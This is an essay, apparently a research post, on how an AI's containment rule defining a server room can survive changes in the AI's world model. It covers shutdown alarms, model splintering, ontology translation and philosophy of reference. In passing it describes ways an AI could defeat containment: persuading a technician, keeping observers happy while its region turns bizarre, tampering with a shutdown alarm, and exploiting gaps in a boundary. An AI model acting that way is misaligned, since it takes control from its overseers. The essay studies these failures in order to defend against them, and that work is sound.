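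This proposal asks the builders to write the region directly in the present ontology. A commenter on the Arbital article calls the problem an artifact of the toy example, and says everyone agrees that writing goals directly in a hard-coded ontology is a dead end. That is a good defence of AI in general, but not of this proposal. The builders would need a different kind of learner, whose ontology can change in ways people can see. Arbital suggests limiting the learner's hypotheses to a language of objects, causes and categories, so that a program can search the list of categories. This could fail if the learner finds no natural way to represent its surroundings in that language and instead uses it to simulate some other program. The list would then stay the same while the real model changed inside the simulation.

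### Alarms long before new physics

A sensitive alarm could go off frequently, because an AI may often find more efficient ways to represent a building. If the AI reorganises part of its model after every hour of running and people need two hours to check each change, it will be switched off two-thirds of the time. The people checking will also grow careless after the first few hundred harmless alarms.

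The best reply is to monitor only the part of the model in which the region is defined. According to Arbital, a realistic AI would use a map with several levels, such as wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. If the definition mentions only walls and doors, a revision of nuclear physics can leave it unchanged and need not shut the AI off. Arbital suggests the problem might be manageable for an AI with known algorithms if programmers can keep up with its updates, or if most routine updates leave certain levels alone. But the article also reports that nobody had yet proposed a way to do probability theory with such maps, even given unlimited computing power. In addition, the switch from floor plan to cable network happens on the same level that the alarm would monitor.

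The builders could also keep the AI's weights fixed while it is in use, as is already done with many language models, and check the definition once for each new version. This would remove most of the alarms, but the AI would learn less on the job. Some alarms would remain, because a model with fixed weights can still develop a new description of the building in its notes and reason from that.

### Why an undefined rule does not stop the AI

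The AI may not stop by itself when its goals no longer make sense, although some earlier work could suggest that it would. De Blanc says that an agent must resolve the crisis before it can plan towards its goals, which could mean that it would stop until then. In his 2011 typology, Armstrong likewise expected an AI to become "catatonic" if its actions could no longer affect the value of its goals.

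Several commenters on the typology disagreed. One wrote that the AI would act for the sake of unlikely worlds in which its actions still mattered, or gather resources to find out whether they could matter. Another thought its subsystems could keep working without direction from the top. In that commenter's example, once the overall goals are meaningless, only a program that manages the AI's memory and does some planning of its own is left to direct behaviour, and the AI "ends up as a memory-managing agent". Nobody has tested this, but in ordinary software a fault in one component rarely stops all the others.

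An Oracle AI has an even simpler reason to keep operating when its ontology changes. Its containment rule is separate from its goal of answering questions, so the rule can fail while the goal remains intact. Armstrong drew up his table for goals, so some of its ratings change when it is applied to a containment rule.

| Result of the crisis | Armstrong's rating for goals | What happens to a containment rule |
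|---|---|---|
| The AI can't make sense of the world | No danger, very unlikely | The AI can't do much, inside or outside |
| Scrambled, and the AI can't influence the result | Low | The rule no longer favours any action, and the AI answers questions without restraint |
| Scrambled, but the AI can influence the result | Very high, perhaps detectable | The AI tries to stay in some bizarre region, which people may notice |
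| A lot of noise | Maximal, hard to detect | The region includes the room and much else, such as the corridor and the telephone line |
| Some noise | High | The walls are off by a little, or the crawl space now counts as inside |

A rule is much more dangerous than a goal when the AI's actions can't affect whether it is met, because the AI then loses a restraint rather than a reason to act. A little noise in the definition is probably less dangerous for a rule than for a goal. Armstrong rated the danger high for goals because human values are complex and a small error can spoil them. A room is simple, and a definition that puts the wall 2 centimetres too far out still confines the AI almost as well, unless the AI is looking for gaps.

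Armstrong hoped that people might notice if an AI's goals became bizarre. A commenter replied that an AI about as intelligent as people would realize that keeping its observers happy was useful, whatever its goals. The same would apply to an AI with a bizarre region and a strong reason to avoid being shut off.

The shutdown therefore needs a separate mechanism. The builders could make the power supply depend on a regular signal from a small program, which evaluates $r$ before each signal and sends it only if the answer is valid. An error, a blank or a crash would then switch the machine off. This works if the rule has become undefined, but not if it gives a definite but wrong answer, as in AIXI-atomic.

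An AI whose goal is to answer questions has a reason to avoid setting off the alarm. It could keep the old list of variables and encode its new physics in them, as AIXI-atomic does without any intent to deceive. One recent proposal for avoiding such motives is to train agents to have preferences only between futures in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent would have no preference between being switched off today and running until next week, so it would have less reason to tamper with the alarm. Whether training can reliably produce that indifference is an open problem.

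### Asking the programmers

Instead of shutting down, the AI could ask its programmers whether the crawl space counts as part of the room. This is less disruptive than a shutdown and gets an answer from the right people. Arbital objects that the AI must then still be able to identify its programmers. If its instructions describe programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and its new physics contains only quantum fields, it can no longer identify either the programmers or the room.

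Defining the programmers by the AI's inputs, for example as whoever types at a certain keyboard, avoids referring to atoms. But then anyone who gets hold of the keyboard counts as a programmer, including a technician whom the AI has persuaded to type what it chooses. A broader definition that still works if the keyboard is replaced has to mention people again, so it depends on the ontology.

A reader gives what is probably the best answer in the comments on the Arbital article. The AI had to learn what a programmer is from language and experience, and it can use the same process to identify the programmers again under a new theory. Its beliefs about who they are would probably adjust automatically and even help it understand the new physics. The commenter says Nick Bostrom had independently arrived at the same response.

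This is persuasive about programmers, who can answer questions and correct a misunderstanding. But if it is right, it also weakens the case for asking, because an AI that can relearn "programmer" can presumably relearn "room". The AI still can't learn in this way what the builders want done with a crawl space they never thought about. Asking is most useful for such questions, and it requires only that the AI can still recognise the people it should ask.

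### Model splintering

Armstrong returned to the subject in 2020 with a broader account, which he called model splintering. It tests whether a change in ontology has made a particular definition ambiguous, which is a narrower test than whether the ontology has changed. *Technical model refinement formalism*, an early version that he later mostly replaced, defines a model as a set of features $F$, a set of environments $E$ and a probability distribution $Q$. For the server room, the features might be the positions of walls and doors, and the environments might be all the arrangements of them that the model is meant to cover.

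A refined model has new features and environments $E^*$. A function $q$ takes some of the new environments back to the old ones by leaving out the added detail. A new rule $r^*$ carries on the old one if

$$r^*(e) = r(q(e))$$

for every new environment $e$ that has an old counterpart. Usually many rules satisfy this. The change splinters the old rule if two of them are about equally natural and disagree about some environment.

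This test gives sensible results on the earlier examples. If the AI starts to distinguish fire doors from ordinary doors, all the natural new rules still pick out the same room, so the AI can keep running. If it discovers the crawl space, "below the tiles" and "below the concrete" both match the old rule wherever the old rule applied, but they give different answers for a device hidden between the two. The AI can then ask the builders whether that space counts as part of the room. Armstrong recommends that an AI become more cautious the more its goals splinter and ask people for guidance where they do, which is less drastic than switching off at every change.

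He also found that checking each update against the one before isn't enough. Suppose that at installation the server room is the only room with a steel door and the only one with cooled air, but the AI's model describes only doors. It learns the region as "behind a steel door". Its model later expands to cover the whole building, and then to include air temperature, and the rule carries over both times. Only a direct comparison between the latest model and the one at installation reveals that "the cooled room" would have fitted the original examples just as well. An alarm should therefore compare each new model with the one in which the builders wrote the definition.

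A definition can also fail when the model hasn't changed. One commenter on Armstrong's account imagines a classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs and has learned to tell them apart by colour. Shown a white cat, it gives the wrong answer, using the same features and probabilities as before. The commenter would distinguish these cases from changes in the model because they call for different precautions, and warns that no measure of uncertainty will catch every bad situation in advance.

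The hardest part of the test is defining "natural". A rule that agrees with $r$ except at 3 a.m. next Tuesday also fits every past case, so without some standard of simplicity, every change would splinter every definition. Armstrong admits that his definition leaves such terms vague and suggests measuring splintering by degree. Somebody also has to supply $q$, because an AI that has moved from particles to fields may not be able to derive it from its new model. If the builders have both $q$ and a standard of simplicity, they need to stop the AI only when the natural rules disagree about something it might do.

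## Translate the region into the new model

Armstrong's test requires someone to supply a function that maps new environments to old ones. Nine years earlier, de Blanc had proposed a way to compute such a function from the old and new models. An AI with that function could keep running when its ontology changed.

De Blanc's function $\phi$ takes the states of the new ontology $O_1$ to the old ontology $O_0$, much as Armstrong's $q$ does for environments. But $\phi$ is stochastic, which means that it can send one new state to a mixture of old ones. The rule for the new states, written $r \circ \phi$, is therefore a weighted average of the old rule's values:

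$$(r \circ \phi)(s_1) = \sum_{s_0 \in O_0} \phi(s_0 \mid s_1)\, r(s_0).$$

### Two models that simulate each other

De Blanc's method works for finite state models. Such a model has a fixed number of states, which the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent takes one of a fixed list of actions, and the world moves to its next state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives one of a fixed list of sensor readings, with probabilities that depend only on the world's new state.

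A few tables of numbers describe such a model completely. Each action $x$ has a transition matrix $T^x$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability of going from state $j$ to state $i$. The output matrix $A$ contains the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The map $\phi$ is also a table, with a row for every old state and a column for every new one.

De Blanc wants $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are the same apart from the names, $\phi$ should pair their states one to one, and if they are nearly the same, $\phi$ should be close to a one-to-one pairing. He thinks the second requirement matters in practice because two models of the same reality should resemble each other.

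To measure how well a map does this, he adds a second map from the old states to the new ones, which he calls $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse. A good pair of maps lets each model simulate the other. For example, one can predict an action's effect in the new model by translating the current state into the old model with $\phi$, applying the old transition matrix, and translating the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. This should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The sensor readings should also agree, so $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$.

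For closeness he uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly a probability distribution $q$ approximates another distribution $p$:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

It is zero if the two are equal, and it becomes large if $q$ gives a low probability to something that is likely under $p$. For a pair of matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences between their columns. He then looks for the two maps that minimise

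$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1}).$$

The formula printed in his paper has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms, so the matrix dimensions don't match. The version above follows his explanation in words.

### The corridor that turns out to be longer

De Blanc tried the method on one small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's intuition is that it should still go to the right end. He would just about accept the cell next to it, since the corridor is longer than expected, but no other cell.

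His program started from random maps and kept making small changes that improved the score. It got stuck at several different maps that no small change could improve. In the best map from ten runs, the end cells map to the old end cells, the second cell maps to the old second cell, and the fourth maps to the old third. The middle cell maps to the old second cell with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. This map preserves the agent's goal, because it gives a value of 1 only to the right-end cell of the new corridor.

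De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the initial information. This is a fair description for the four old cells, which return to themselves with a probability of at least 0.85, but it overstates the recovery for the new ones. The second and fourth new cells return to themselves with a probability of 0.715, and the middle cell with a probability of only 0.276. The old model, used through the two maps, also simulates movement around the middle poorly. An agent that moves left from the fourth cell is certain to land in the middle one, but the simulation gives this a probability of 0.27.

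### A containment rule for the corridor

De Blanc doesn't discuss containment, but his published map is enough to calculate what would happen to a containment rule. Suppose first that the builders allow the agent only in the left-end cell. The old rule gives the four cells the values 1, 0, 0 and 0. The map sends only the new left-end cell to the old left end, so the rule carries over exactly, giving the new left-end cell a 1 and the other four cells a 0.

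Now suppose they allow the two left cells, which make up the left half of the old corridor. Each new cell's value is then the probability that $\phi$ sends it to one of those two:

$$r \circ \phi = (1,\; 1,\; 0.503,\; 0,\; 0).$$

The first two cells are inside, the last two are outside, and the middle cell is undecided.

Neither the sensors nor the agent's movements can determine whether the middle cell matches the old second cell or the old third. The sensors mark the ends of the corridor and give the same reading everywhere in between. The middle cell is two steps from each end, while the old second cell was one step from the left end and two from the right, and the old third cell was the reverse. Each of the two old cells therefore matches the middle cell's distance from only one end.

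The extra three thousandths above one half are arbitrary. Swapping left and right throughout the example gives the same corridor, so the mirror image of de Blanc's map has exactly the same score, but its value for the middle cell is 0.496. If the rule lets the agent go wherever the value is above one half, the agent can enter the middle cell under de Blanc's map but not under its mirror image, and the random numbers at the start of the search determine which map it gets.

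The problem comes from where the boundary is, not from the middle cell itself. If the builders had allowed every cell except the two ends, the new rule would give the five cells the values 0, 1, 0.999, 1 and 0. The middle cell would then be clearly inside, because this boundary separates places that the sensors can distinguish.

The builders still have to decide whether the middle cell counts as inside the region. The AI should ask them rather than treat 0.503 as a probability, because it isn't uncertain about any fact. It knows which cell it is in and how long the corridor is. If it did treat 0.503 as a probability, and the builders had set a penalty of 100 for being outside, it would expect a penalty of about 50 in the middle cell and would go there for any answer worth more than that.

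A stricter rule could require a value of at least 0.99. This would keep the agent out of the middle cell but shrink the region from half of the corridor to two fifths. For containment, a region that is too small is usually better than one that is too large. However, an agent standing in the middle cell when it revises its model would then be outside the region without having moved.

### What the method leaves out

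De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is not computationally tractable for large ontologies. For example, a floor plan with 20 doors, each open or shut, has about a million states. If the new model has as many, $\phi$ has about a trillion entries, and the search has to adjust them all. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, models with time steps of different lengths, and agents whose sensors or motors change, as would happen if somebody installed a second camera in the server room.

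He also suggests that the programmers describe a family of possible ontologies and translate the goal into each of them before turning the agent on. This would suit a containment rule well, because people could inspect the undecided cases beforehand. It helps only if the AI's next ontology belongs to that family, and there is little reason to expect that for new physics.

In the forum discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter thought the subject involves so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms "seems doomed or at least highly premature". Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes when its two arguments are swapped. His criterion partly answers this objection because it compares the models in both directions and so treats the old and new models alike.

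A worse problem is that the divergence becomes infinite when the approximation gives zero probability to something that has a chance of happening. Suppose the AI gave up its old model because of a camera reading that was impossible in every state of that model. Then $A_0\phi$ gives that reading a probability of zero whatever $\phi$ is. Every map gets an infinitely bad score, so the criterion can't be used to choose among them. A small allowance for error in the old model would fix this, but someone would have to choose its size.

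The criterion depends only on structure, so it can also fail to distinguish two places that have the same structure. If the AI's sensors and actions work the same way in the two identical server rooms, one above the other, a map that swaps the rooms scores as well as one that matches each room to itself. The translated rule could then be unambiguous but confine the AI to the wrong floor.

The corridor is also an easy test of the method. Pärnpuu argues that the ontology problem is several problems of different difficulty. Some are changes of granularity, in which the new model describes the same surroundings in more or less detail. Even these range from easy to extremely hard. In others, the level of detail stays the same and the context changes. A fifth cell is about the simplest change of granularity one could devise, and the method still leaves a question open.

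### Rebinding a rule in a learned model

AI safety researchers call the task of attaching an old goal to a new model the utility rebinding problem. When the imaginary diamond-maker learns nuclear physics, the obvious common-sense answer is for it to take "carbon atom" to mean a nucleus with six protons and carry on. Nobody has a formula that reliably produces such answers. AIXI-atomic avoids the problem only because it cannot leave its classical ontology. De Blanc's criterion is a candidate for small models whose states somebody has listed, but a learned model may be a program that predicts the camera's output without the list that $\phi$ requires.

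A more recent proposal suits learned models better. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) studies how to learn what people want from their feedback when those people misunderstand what an AI is doing. Lang and Forré describe a person's ontology as a finite list of features, such as "the server is in the room" or "the door is open". Every possible course of events $\xi$ has a list of feature strengths $\lambda(\xi)$, and the person's overall valuation of it is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by a fixed weight.

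The AI has its own, usually much longer, list of feature strengths $\hat\lambda(\xi)$. A linear ontology translation is a matrix $\Psi$ that turns the AI's list into the person's:

$$\Psi\,\hat\lambda(\xi) = \lambda(\xi) \quad \text{for every possible } \xi.$$

As a second condition, Lang and Forré require $\Psi$ to reproduce what the person believes about each observation, including the mistaken beliefs. They prove that if such a translation exists, the AI's model can express any valuation the person might have, together with the feedback the person would give. If the feedback also leaves no ambiguity in the AI's model, it determines the right valuation, and nobody has to know the person's own list of features.

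This would help a lot with the server room, because the builders could not write down everything they mean by "in the room". The hope that real systems satisfy the condition comes from sparse autoencoders, which use much the same kind of linear map to break down a language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Lang and Forré present the proposal as preliminary and report no experiments.

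The assumption of linearity is stronger than it looks, because the translation exists only if "in the room" is a weighted sum of features in the AI's model. Suppose the AI stores the server's position along the building as a single number of metres, and the room runs from 0 to 10. "In the room" then equals 1 between those numbers and 0 elsewhere, and no multiple of the position gives those values. The model would need other features as well, and an AI that moves from a floor plan to a network of cables may lose them.

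The feedback can also leave out something important. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a person rates four pieces of code and overlooks a security hole in one of them. The ratings then fit a valuation that rewards security holes as well as they fit the true one. They show that adding a fifth piece of code, with a hole that the person does notice, removes the ambiguity. Similarly, if builders approve a hundred positions of the equipment in the server room without noticing the crawl space, their approvals give no information about crawl spaces. The equivalent remedy is to put a device above the ceiling tiles and show it to the builders.

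In another example that bears on the two identical rooms, a robot hand moves on a grid of four squares and can press a button. The person watches from below and can't see how high anything is. If the AI may assume that the person doesn't care about the orientation of the scene, it can determine what the person wants from the feedback. Without that assumption, it can't, because adding a valuation that rewards a press in one arrangement and punishes it in the mirror image would not change the feedback. The assumption is sensible for a button but dangerous for a containment rule, since the builders care whether the AI is on the ground floor or the floor above.

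Even a perfect linear translation would not settle whether the middle cell of a five-cell corridor is in the left half. Lang and Forré assume that $\lambda$ has a value for every course of events, even those the person can't evaluate. But if the builders never decided whether the left half includes the middle cell, there is no value for $\Psi$ to match.

### What would make a translation correct

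Philosophers of science have long asked a similar question: when a new theory replaces an old one, what, if anything, did the old theory's terms refer to? Thomas Kuhn gave the most pessimistic answer. In a passage quoted in Norton (2017), *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, he says that Newton's "mass" and Einstein's do not refer to the same thing, because Newton's mass is conserved and Einstein's can be converted into energy. If every change of theory changed what terms refer to in this way, no translation of a containment rule could be correct. The three answers below are more hopeful, and they lead to different conclusions about the middle cell.

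David Lewis gave the first in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). He defines a theory's new terms by the roles the theory gives them. He replaces the new terms with blanks, keeps the vocabulary people already understood, and looks for things in the world that would fill the blanks and make the theory true. If exactly one set of things does this, the terms name those things. If nothing fits exactly but something comes near enough, Lewis is willing to say the terms name that. If nothing comes near enough, they name nothing, as with "phlogiston", the substance chemists once thought burning bodies gave off.

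This suggests that the builders could also rebind a rule by defining the room by its role, for instance as the enclosed space that has one door and contains the machine the AI runs on. The AI could then search each new model for whatever fills that role, and no one would have to construct $\phi$ separately. Similarly, Lewis thinks the laws connecting an old scientific theory to a new one can follow from the new theory and the definitions of the old terms.

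Builders who define the region by its role have to choose how much to include in the description. Lewis points out that a stronger theory is less likely to fit several things and more likely to fit nothing. If the builders add "in the basement," they rule out the identical room upstairs, but if the building has no basement, they rule out every room.

In the corridor, "the left half" meant a stretch that starts at the left end, contains two cells and leaves two cells to its right. No stretch of a five-cell corridor fits this exactly, but the first two cells come close, with one too many left outside, and so do the first three, with one too many inside. Lewis says that when several candidates fit a theory, its terms name nothing, and he would treat near fits the same way if they tie. On his account, then, the tie over the middle cell means that "the left half" names nothing, so even the left-end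 cell, which is inside on either reading, is no longer in it.

Lewis also gives a reason why de Blanc's method would run into this difficulty. Lewis's definitions rely on a rich vocabulary that keeps its meaning when the theory changes, and he says he would not be surprised if anyone who used only observation terms had trouble with multiple candidates. In de Blanc's models, the old and new ontologies share only the vocabulary of sensor readings and actions.

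Hartry Field's answer preserves more of the region. In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), he argued that an old term can partially denote two things at once, with "mass" as his main example. Relativity has two quantities where Newton had one. Rest mass is the same for every observer, while relativistic mass increases with speed. For an observer at rest relative to the Sun, a 30-kilogram server has about 0.15 milligrams more relativistic mass than rest mass. Newton believed that mass is the same for every observer and that momentum is mass times velocity. Rest mass satisfies the first principle and relativistic mass satisfies the second, but neither satisfies both.

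Field's later paper *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* illustrates the idea with the phrase "heavier than". Before Newton, people did not distinguish mass from weight, and the phrase partly stood for each. If one object has both more mass and more weight than another, it is definitely heavier in their sense. If an object on the Moon has more mass but less weight than an object on Earth, there is no fact of the matter about which is heavier in that sense.

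On this account, "the left half" of the corridor partially denotes the first two cells and partially denotes the first three. Both readings put the first two cells inside and the last two outside, but there is no fact about whether the middle cell is inside. A containment rule can handle this by letting the AI enter only the cells that are inside on every reading. This gives the same region as the strict 0.99 threshold, but for a better reason, because it no longer treats the lack of a decision about the middle cell as a 50% chance that the cell is inside.

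Some philosophers, notably Timothy Williamson, hold that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. On that view, there would be a hidden fact about the middle cell, and 0.503 could be a reasonable estimate of it. Field finds this "beyond belief". He compares such cases with the two square roots of −1, $i$ and $-i$. Swapping them in every mathematical statement leaves all the true statements true. If an isolated community had its own symbols for the two roots, no fact could show which of its symbols meant our $i$. The two maps of the corridor, which are mirror images of each other, are in much the same position.

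The square roots also show that some choices have to be made together. If the community's first symbol stands for one root, its second must stand for the other. Suppose the builders confine one AI to the left half of the corridor and another to the right half so that the two never meet. If each AI decides on its own whether the middle cell is in its half, both may decide that it is. To prevent this, they have to decide together or both stay out of the cell.

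John Earman and Arthur Fine rejected Field's conclusion in a 1977 reply entitled *Against Indeterminacy*. The case for a single referent of "mass" is easiest to see in Lange (2001), *The Most Famous Equation*, which defends rest mass without discussing Field's argument. A body's energy $E$ and momentum $p$ differ from one observer to another, but everyone who combines them as

$$\sqrt{(E/c)^2 - p^2} = mc$$

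gets the same result, and the $m$ in it is rest mass. On the standard interpretation of relativity, only quantities on which all observers agree belong to the world itself. The others partly reflect the observer's point of view. Lange therefore recommends using "mass" for rest mass alone and dropping the term "relativistic mass".

If that is right, the new theory itself can supply a reason to prefer one candidate, and an AI that understands the theory well could find it. This would settle many cases that look undecided at first, but it doesn't settle how to treat the middle cell. In the old corridor, the two halves were mirror images, did not overlap, and together covered everything. With five cells, the halves can have any two of these properties but not all three. Leaving the middle cell out of both halves gives up full coverage, putting it in both creates an overlap, and giving it to one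 side breaks the symmetry. Relativity gives physicists a reason to value agreement among observers when they define mass, but nothing about a corridor gives anyone a reason to value full coverage above avoiding overlap.

The right translation depends on why the builders divided the corridor. If they wanted to keep two AIs apart, it leaves the middle cell out of both halves, because the AIs could meet in an overlap, while an empty cell between them does no harm. If they wanted two cleaning robots to cover the whole floor, an overlap is harmless, but a cell left out of both halves would stay dirty. Neither model contains the builders' purpose, so no method that compares only the models can find it.

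Builders can avoid many of these questions by choosing boundaries that can't easily be confused with similar ones. Papineau (1996) argues in *Theory-Dependent Terms* that theoretical terms are imprecisely defined but that this doesn't normally make their reference indeterminate. Norton explains why with a bag of coins that weigh about 5 grams each and 51 grams together. The bag must hold ten coins, because it can't hold 10.2. Reference is stable in the same way when the possible referents are far apart, or "sparse". Norton thinks this is true of "mass", since both theories give the Moon the same mass to within a tiny error and there is nothing else similar that the word could mean.

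When the candidates are "dense", even a slight change can shift the reference from one to the next. Norton's example is a new state marked out on featureless territory, where a wobble in the line on the map could be part of the real border or a slip of the pen. He contrasts this with the old city of Jerusalem, where a wall marks the boundary. The corridor's left end is like the walled city and its midpoint is like the line on the map, which is why the rule based on the left end still worked with the fifth cell and the rule based on the midpoint did not.

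For the same reason, a steel wall makes a better boundary than the middle of a floor. But the distance between the candidates depends on what the AI's model contains. For example, the ceiling of the server room was the only candidate until the AI discovered the crawl space.

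## Tie the region to objects instead of coordinates

Besides keeping rival boundaries at a distance, a steel wall gives the builders something to point at. The rule can then refer to whatever they pointed at, even if their theory of it is wrong. The 2012 phrase "this lead box right here" works in this way. If the AI learns that the lead is really an alloy, or that all matter consists of fields, the builders have still pointed at the same box. The wall's location doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it, whereas coordinates need a theory that connects the numbers to the ground.

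### Reference by pointing

On an older view in the philosophy of language, a name refers to whatever fits a description in the speaker's mind. Lewis's definitions by role are related to this view but more sophisticated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) recounts Saul Kripke's objection that people can refer to someone without knowing a description that fits only him. Most people know only that Feynman was a physicist, which is true of many others, but when they ask who Feynman was, they are asking about him.

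In his 1970 lectures *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke gives a different picture of how names refer. Someone points to a star and names it Alpha Centauri. Others pick up the name, intending to use it for the same thing, and this chain connects later speakers to the star. The chain doesn't depend on the first speaker's beliefs about what the star is, so someone who thought it was a hole in the sky would still have named the same object.

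Kripke treats words for substances in much the same way. Gold is the substance that makes up almost all the samples in a certain set, and "almost all" leaves room for a few pieces of fool's gold. When chemists found that gold is the element with atomic number 79, they discovered what people had been talking about all along, and the word kept its meaning. Kripke allows that even the yellowness of gold might turn out to be an optical illusion.

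Hilary Putnam reached a similar conclusion in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) with a thought experiment. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that its lakes and seas contain a liquid with a complicated formula, XYZ, that looks and tastes like water. In 1750 nobody on either planet could tell the two liquids apart. A speaker on Earth and a double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts, yet the word "water" referred to H₂O when the first used it and to XYZ when the second did. What the word refers to therefore depends partly on what the speaker points at and on a relation such as "the same liquid as this". Scientists may take a long time to work out what bears that relation to the sample. Philosophers call this view externalism, and the philosopher Sarah Sawyer says that "we're all externalists now" in a New Statesman (2025) article.

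Kripke and Putnam's account of reference suits a rule that has to survive a change of theory, though they were not writing about containment. It also suits an AI that plans by comparing possible futures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* explains that a name in Kripke's sense is a rigid designator, which picks out the same object in every possible world where that object exists, whatever the inhabitants call it. If the region is "the room with SERVER ROOM on its door", the AI can change the region by moving the sign to another door. The builders can prevent this by naming a particular room, because the name still refers to that room after the sign has moved.

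This also exposes a flaw in defining the room by its role. "The enclosed space that has one door and contains the machine the AI runs on" fits any one-door room the AI transfers itself to. The builders can fix the definition by adding "at noon on the day of installation". The description then picks out a room once, and the rule keeps referring to that room even if the AI later runs somewhere else.

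The builders also have to turn the pointing into something an AI can use after they leave. They could store laser scans and photographs from the day of installation, and define the region as the enclosure that produced them. If its model of physics changed, the AI would look in the new model for whatever produced those records. Taping a photograph over the lens wouldn't satisfy this rule, because the records date from before the AI could tamper with the camera. But the walls were only one cause of the records, along with the lamps, the lens and the person who pressed the button.

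### What pointing leaves open

The difficulty of saying which cause counts is called the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". Jutronić (2019), in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*, illustrates it with a cat called Nana. The person who names her may see only a head peering round a corner, so why does "Nana" refer to the whole cat and not to the visible part, or to the cat during that minute? The same problem arises with words for kinds, since someone who points at a horse is also pointing at a mammal, a vertebrate and perhaps a pet.

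A builder who points at a wall is also pointing at a panel, a coat of paint, the inner face of the steel, and one side of an enclosure. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny proposed that the person who gives a name must think of the thing under some general category, such as "animal" or "material object". This would work for the wall, but it brings back a description that comes from an ontology. If the AI's new model has no material objects, "the material object in front of the camera" has the same problem as "the carbon atoms in front of the camera".

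Other philosophers have tried to do without the description. Sterelny suggested that a person can name a kind if they can reliably recognise its members. Richard Miller objected that anybody who can recognise kangaroos can also recognise hopping marsupials and tourist attractions. He proposed instead that the animal causes the ability to recognise kangaroos *because* it is a kangaroo. Jutronić replies that the same animal is both a kangaroo and a marsupial, so the namer still has to think of it as one or the other. Devitt wondered in 2002 whether this was more a problem for psychology than for philosophy, and Jutronić expects the answer to come from research on how brains represent things. For an AI, the equivalent would be research on which similarities its network has learned to respond to.

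Even if that research succeeds, the analogy between rooms and water is weaker than it looks. Chemists can discover whether a liquid is the same substance as the sample because water has a hidden structure, but we don't expect science to discover whether a room is still the same room after the owners knock through a wall.

Both philosophers foresaw that pointing could go wrong. Putnam notes that if he defines "water" by pointing at a glass that turns out to hold gin, he does not intend anyone to accept the definition, and "fallback" conditions apply. Kripke says that if a sample of gold had turned out to contain no single substance, people might have decided that there were two kinds of gold or dropped the word. Astronomers did something similar when Alpha Centauri turned out to be several stars, keeping the name for the group and giving each star its own label. People can settle such cases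 as they arise, but a containment rule needs its fallback specified in advance. The safest fallback is probably for the AI to stop and ask when what the builders pointed at turns out not to be a single thing.

### Which objects survive a change of model

The builders would like to know beforehand which objects a future model is certain to represent. John Wentworth and David Lorell give a partial answer in *Natural Latents*. They consider two agents, here the builders and the AI, who predict the same two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent explains the connection between the observations with a latent, a variable that it does not observe directly. The builders' latent is $\Lambda$ and the AI's is $\Lambda^*$. *Natural Latents* gives conditions under which the builders can be sure that $\Lambda$ is a function of $\Lambda^*$, so that anyone who knew the AI's variable could in principle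 work out theirs.

The theorem assumes agreement on observables, which means that both models give the same probabilities to every combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$. It also assumes mediation. Each latent must account for everything the two observations have in common, so that they are independent once it is known:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda),$$

and likewise for $\Lambda^*$. The builders' latent must then meet a condition called redundancy, which is that either observation alone is enough to work it out:

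$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

A natural latent is a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The temperature of a gas is an example, at least approximately. A thermometer gives the same reading in any part of the container, and given the temperature, the motion of the molecules in one part provides no further information about those in a distant part.

If the builders' latent $\Lambda$ is natural, it is a function of the AI's latent $\Lambda^*$, whatever $\Lambda^*$ is. Both observations contain the value of $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda^*$ must contain it too, because $\Lambda^*$ accounts for everything they share. If $\Lambda^*$ is also natural, each latent is a function of the other.

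Redundancy is also necessary to guarantee a translation into every model the theorem allows. The AI might have no interesting concepts and use the raw data $X_1$ as its latent, which the theorem permits because $X_1$ trivially accounts for whatever $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common. For a translation to exist, the builders' latent must then be a function of $X_1$ alone. The AI could equally use $X_2$, so the builders' latent must also be a function of $X_2$ alone, which makes it redundant.

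Real walls and cameras never satisfy these conditions exactly, so it matters that the theorem tolerates errors. Let $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ be the uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains after one observation, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Let $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ measure how much of the connection between the observations $\Lambda^*$ fails to explain. Then the uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains for someone who knows $\Lambda^*$ is at most

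$$\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

In the paper's worked example, a person tosses a biased coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails was more common in each. The batches nearly always agree, and knowing one leaves, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's result. Any latent that explains the connection between the batches therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

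### A wall and a line through the air

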